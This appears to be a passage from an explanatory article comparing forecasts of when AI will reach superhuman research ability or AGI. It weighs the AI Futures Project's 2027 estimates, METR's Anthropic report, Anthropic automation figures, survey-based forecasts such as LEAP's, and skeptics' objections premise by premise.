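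They responded by moving their dates much earlier, and all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is the closest the update comes to a date for AGI.

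The update combines several methods of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
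| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on evidence from the same company. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the largest influence on their forecasts. The February date also comes from the small fraction of model runs that already had very fast progress. When the researchers also required the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later. They had not settled on why the model had been wrong, and said they published quickly because the subject was urgent.

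Anthropic's automation figures show how much a forecast depends on the type of curve. GovAI reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A straight line through these points reaches 100% in November 2027. If the odds (the automated share divided by the remaining share) instead keep multiplying at the same rate, as one might assume for a benchmark score, the automated share reaches 92% by January 2027. Either forecast could be wrong if the last tenth of the work is much harder to automate than the rest, as is often the case.

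In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then became skeptical. One objection is that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That still leaves a factor of 2/1.24, or about 1.6, to explain, which is not far below 1.7.

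A stronger objection concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported speedups of up to 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speedup, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare its latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the total speedup from AI must be larger.

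Large revisions are common in this kind of forecasting. Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, partly because of corrections to the model, and is now around the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Small changes in inputs can greatly change a forecast that compounds growth, so the latest date should have a wide interval even if the latest evidence is good.

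### What each forecast counts as AGI

The forecasts in the next table also describe different events. The AI researchers' answer comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023. Sentinel is a group of forecasters who watch for large-scale catastrophes, and Nextgov/FCW reported the group's new date in November 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
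|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | 1% by 2030 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 9% by 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
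| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the economy as much.

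LEAP's definition is fairly demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

The often-quoted medians of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Laplace's rule gives 25% by 2050. For 2039, the experts' forecasts imply about 20%, and the rule gives 15%. Their forecast for the next decade or so is therefore much closer to a base rate than to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

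Timing explains part of this difference. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved a Millennium problem and before METR reported on Anthropic. But the panelists already knew that time horizons had grown quickly, and most still gave dates decades away. Generalists can also arrive at dates close to the trend modellers', as Sentinel's members did.

### Accepting the trend but not the date

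In 2020, Cotra built a model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. The model's median date was 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 in 2022. With the superforecasters' median forecasts for chip prices, spending and algorithms from the 2022 tournament, the same model gives about 2090. Slower assumed growth alone therefore delays the date by 40 to 50 years.

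But the superforecasters' dates were later still. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then. Most of them evidently doubted that the growth in computing power they expected would be enough to transform the economy.

Ege Erdil, a trend modeller who helped devise the continuous version of Laplace's rule, gave a late date for a similar reason. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he accepted that AI was improving quickly on benchmarks but did not expect remote work to be fully automated until around 2045. Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with checkable answers. A job also involves keeping a project on course for months, noticing when the instructions are wrong, and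 learning from colleagues. Developers have much less data for training AI to do these things. Erdil also expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit how much AI could speed up its own development.

The time horizon was below two hours when Erdil wrote. Its growth since then shows that AI can stay on course for longer than before, but shows this only for tasks that are easy to grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

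If the 33-fold gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, real work will follow the benchmark trend about 20 months later. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A one-hour horizon on real work would reach a work year in under four years if it doubled every four months, but would take 11 years if it doubled once a year.

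Growth on real work may look slower than it is, because people give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves. Data like these could still eventually show whether benchmark growth carries over to jobs, but five months is too short to tell.

### The argument, premise by premise

A forecaster who uses the rising line on METR's chart to predict AGI within a few years has to accept all of the following premises.

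| Premise | Who doubts it, and why |
|---|---|
| The measure will keep tracking the same ability | Lewis, because AI ability has no scale with equal units |
| The trend will continue until AI reaches the threshold | The tournament's superforecasters, who expected investment to grow slowly |
| An AI that reaches the threshold can do the real job | Erdil and Naam, because real work is messier than a test |
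| Automated research will make progress accelerate | Erdil, because experiments need computing power |
| Automated research will soon produce AI that matches experts in other fields | People with late dates, because data from those fields are slow to collect |
| Companies will sell it cheaply enough, and people will agree that it is AGI | Skeptics who expect slow adoption, if the definition requires it |

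Trend modellers accept the first five premises, at least as more likely than not, and often choose a definition of AGI that makes the last one unnecessary. People who start from base rates can give the whole argument a low probability because past arguments for imminent AGI also seemed persuasive and were wrong, so they usually don't need to reject any particular premise.

Rejecting some premises changes the date much more than rejecting others. Without any feedback from AI research, a one-year horizon arrives in June 2029 instead of June 2028, the date in the earlier table. A forecaster who predicts 2050 has to expect the trend to slow a lot, or think that AGI requires something the trend doesn't measure.

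Tadepalli points out that METR's report has no bearing on whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, so it is no reason for someone who expected progress to stall at that stage to change their mind. Progress could stall there because an AI company can test a new training method within days, but a new medical treatment or sales strategy can take months or years to show results, and faster computers don't shorten the wait.

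The best evidence on the other side is that general-purpose models have already improved in many fields without separate research on each. They have roughly matched the best people at virology tests and forecasting. But the answers in both can be checked, and AI has no comparable record yet at running a clinic or negotiating a treaty.
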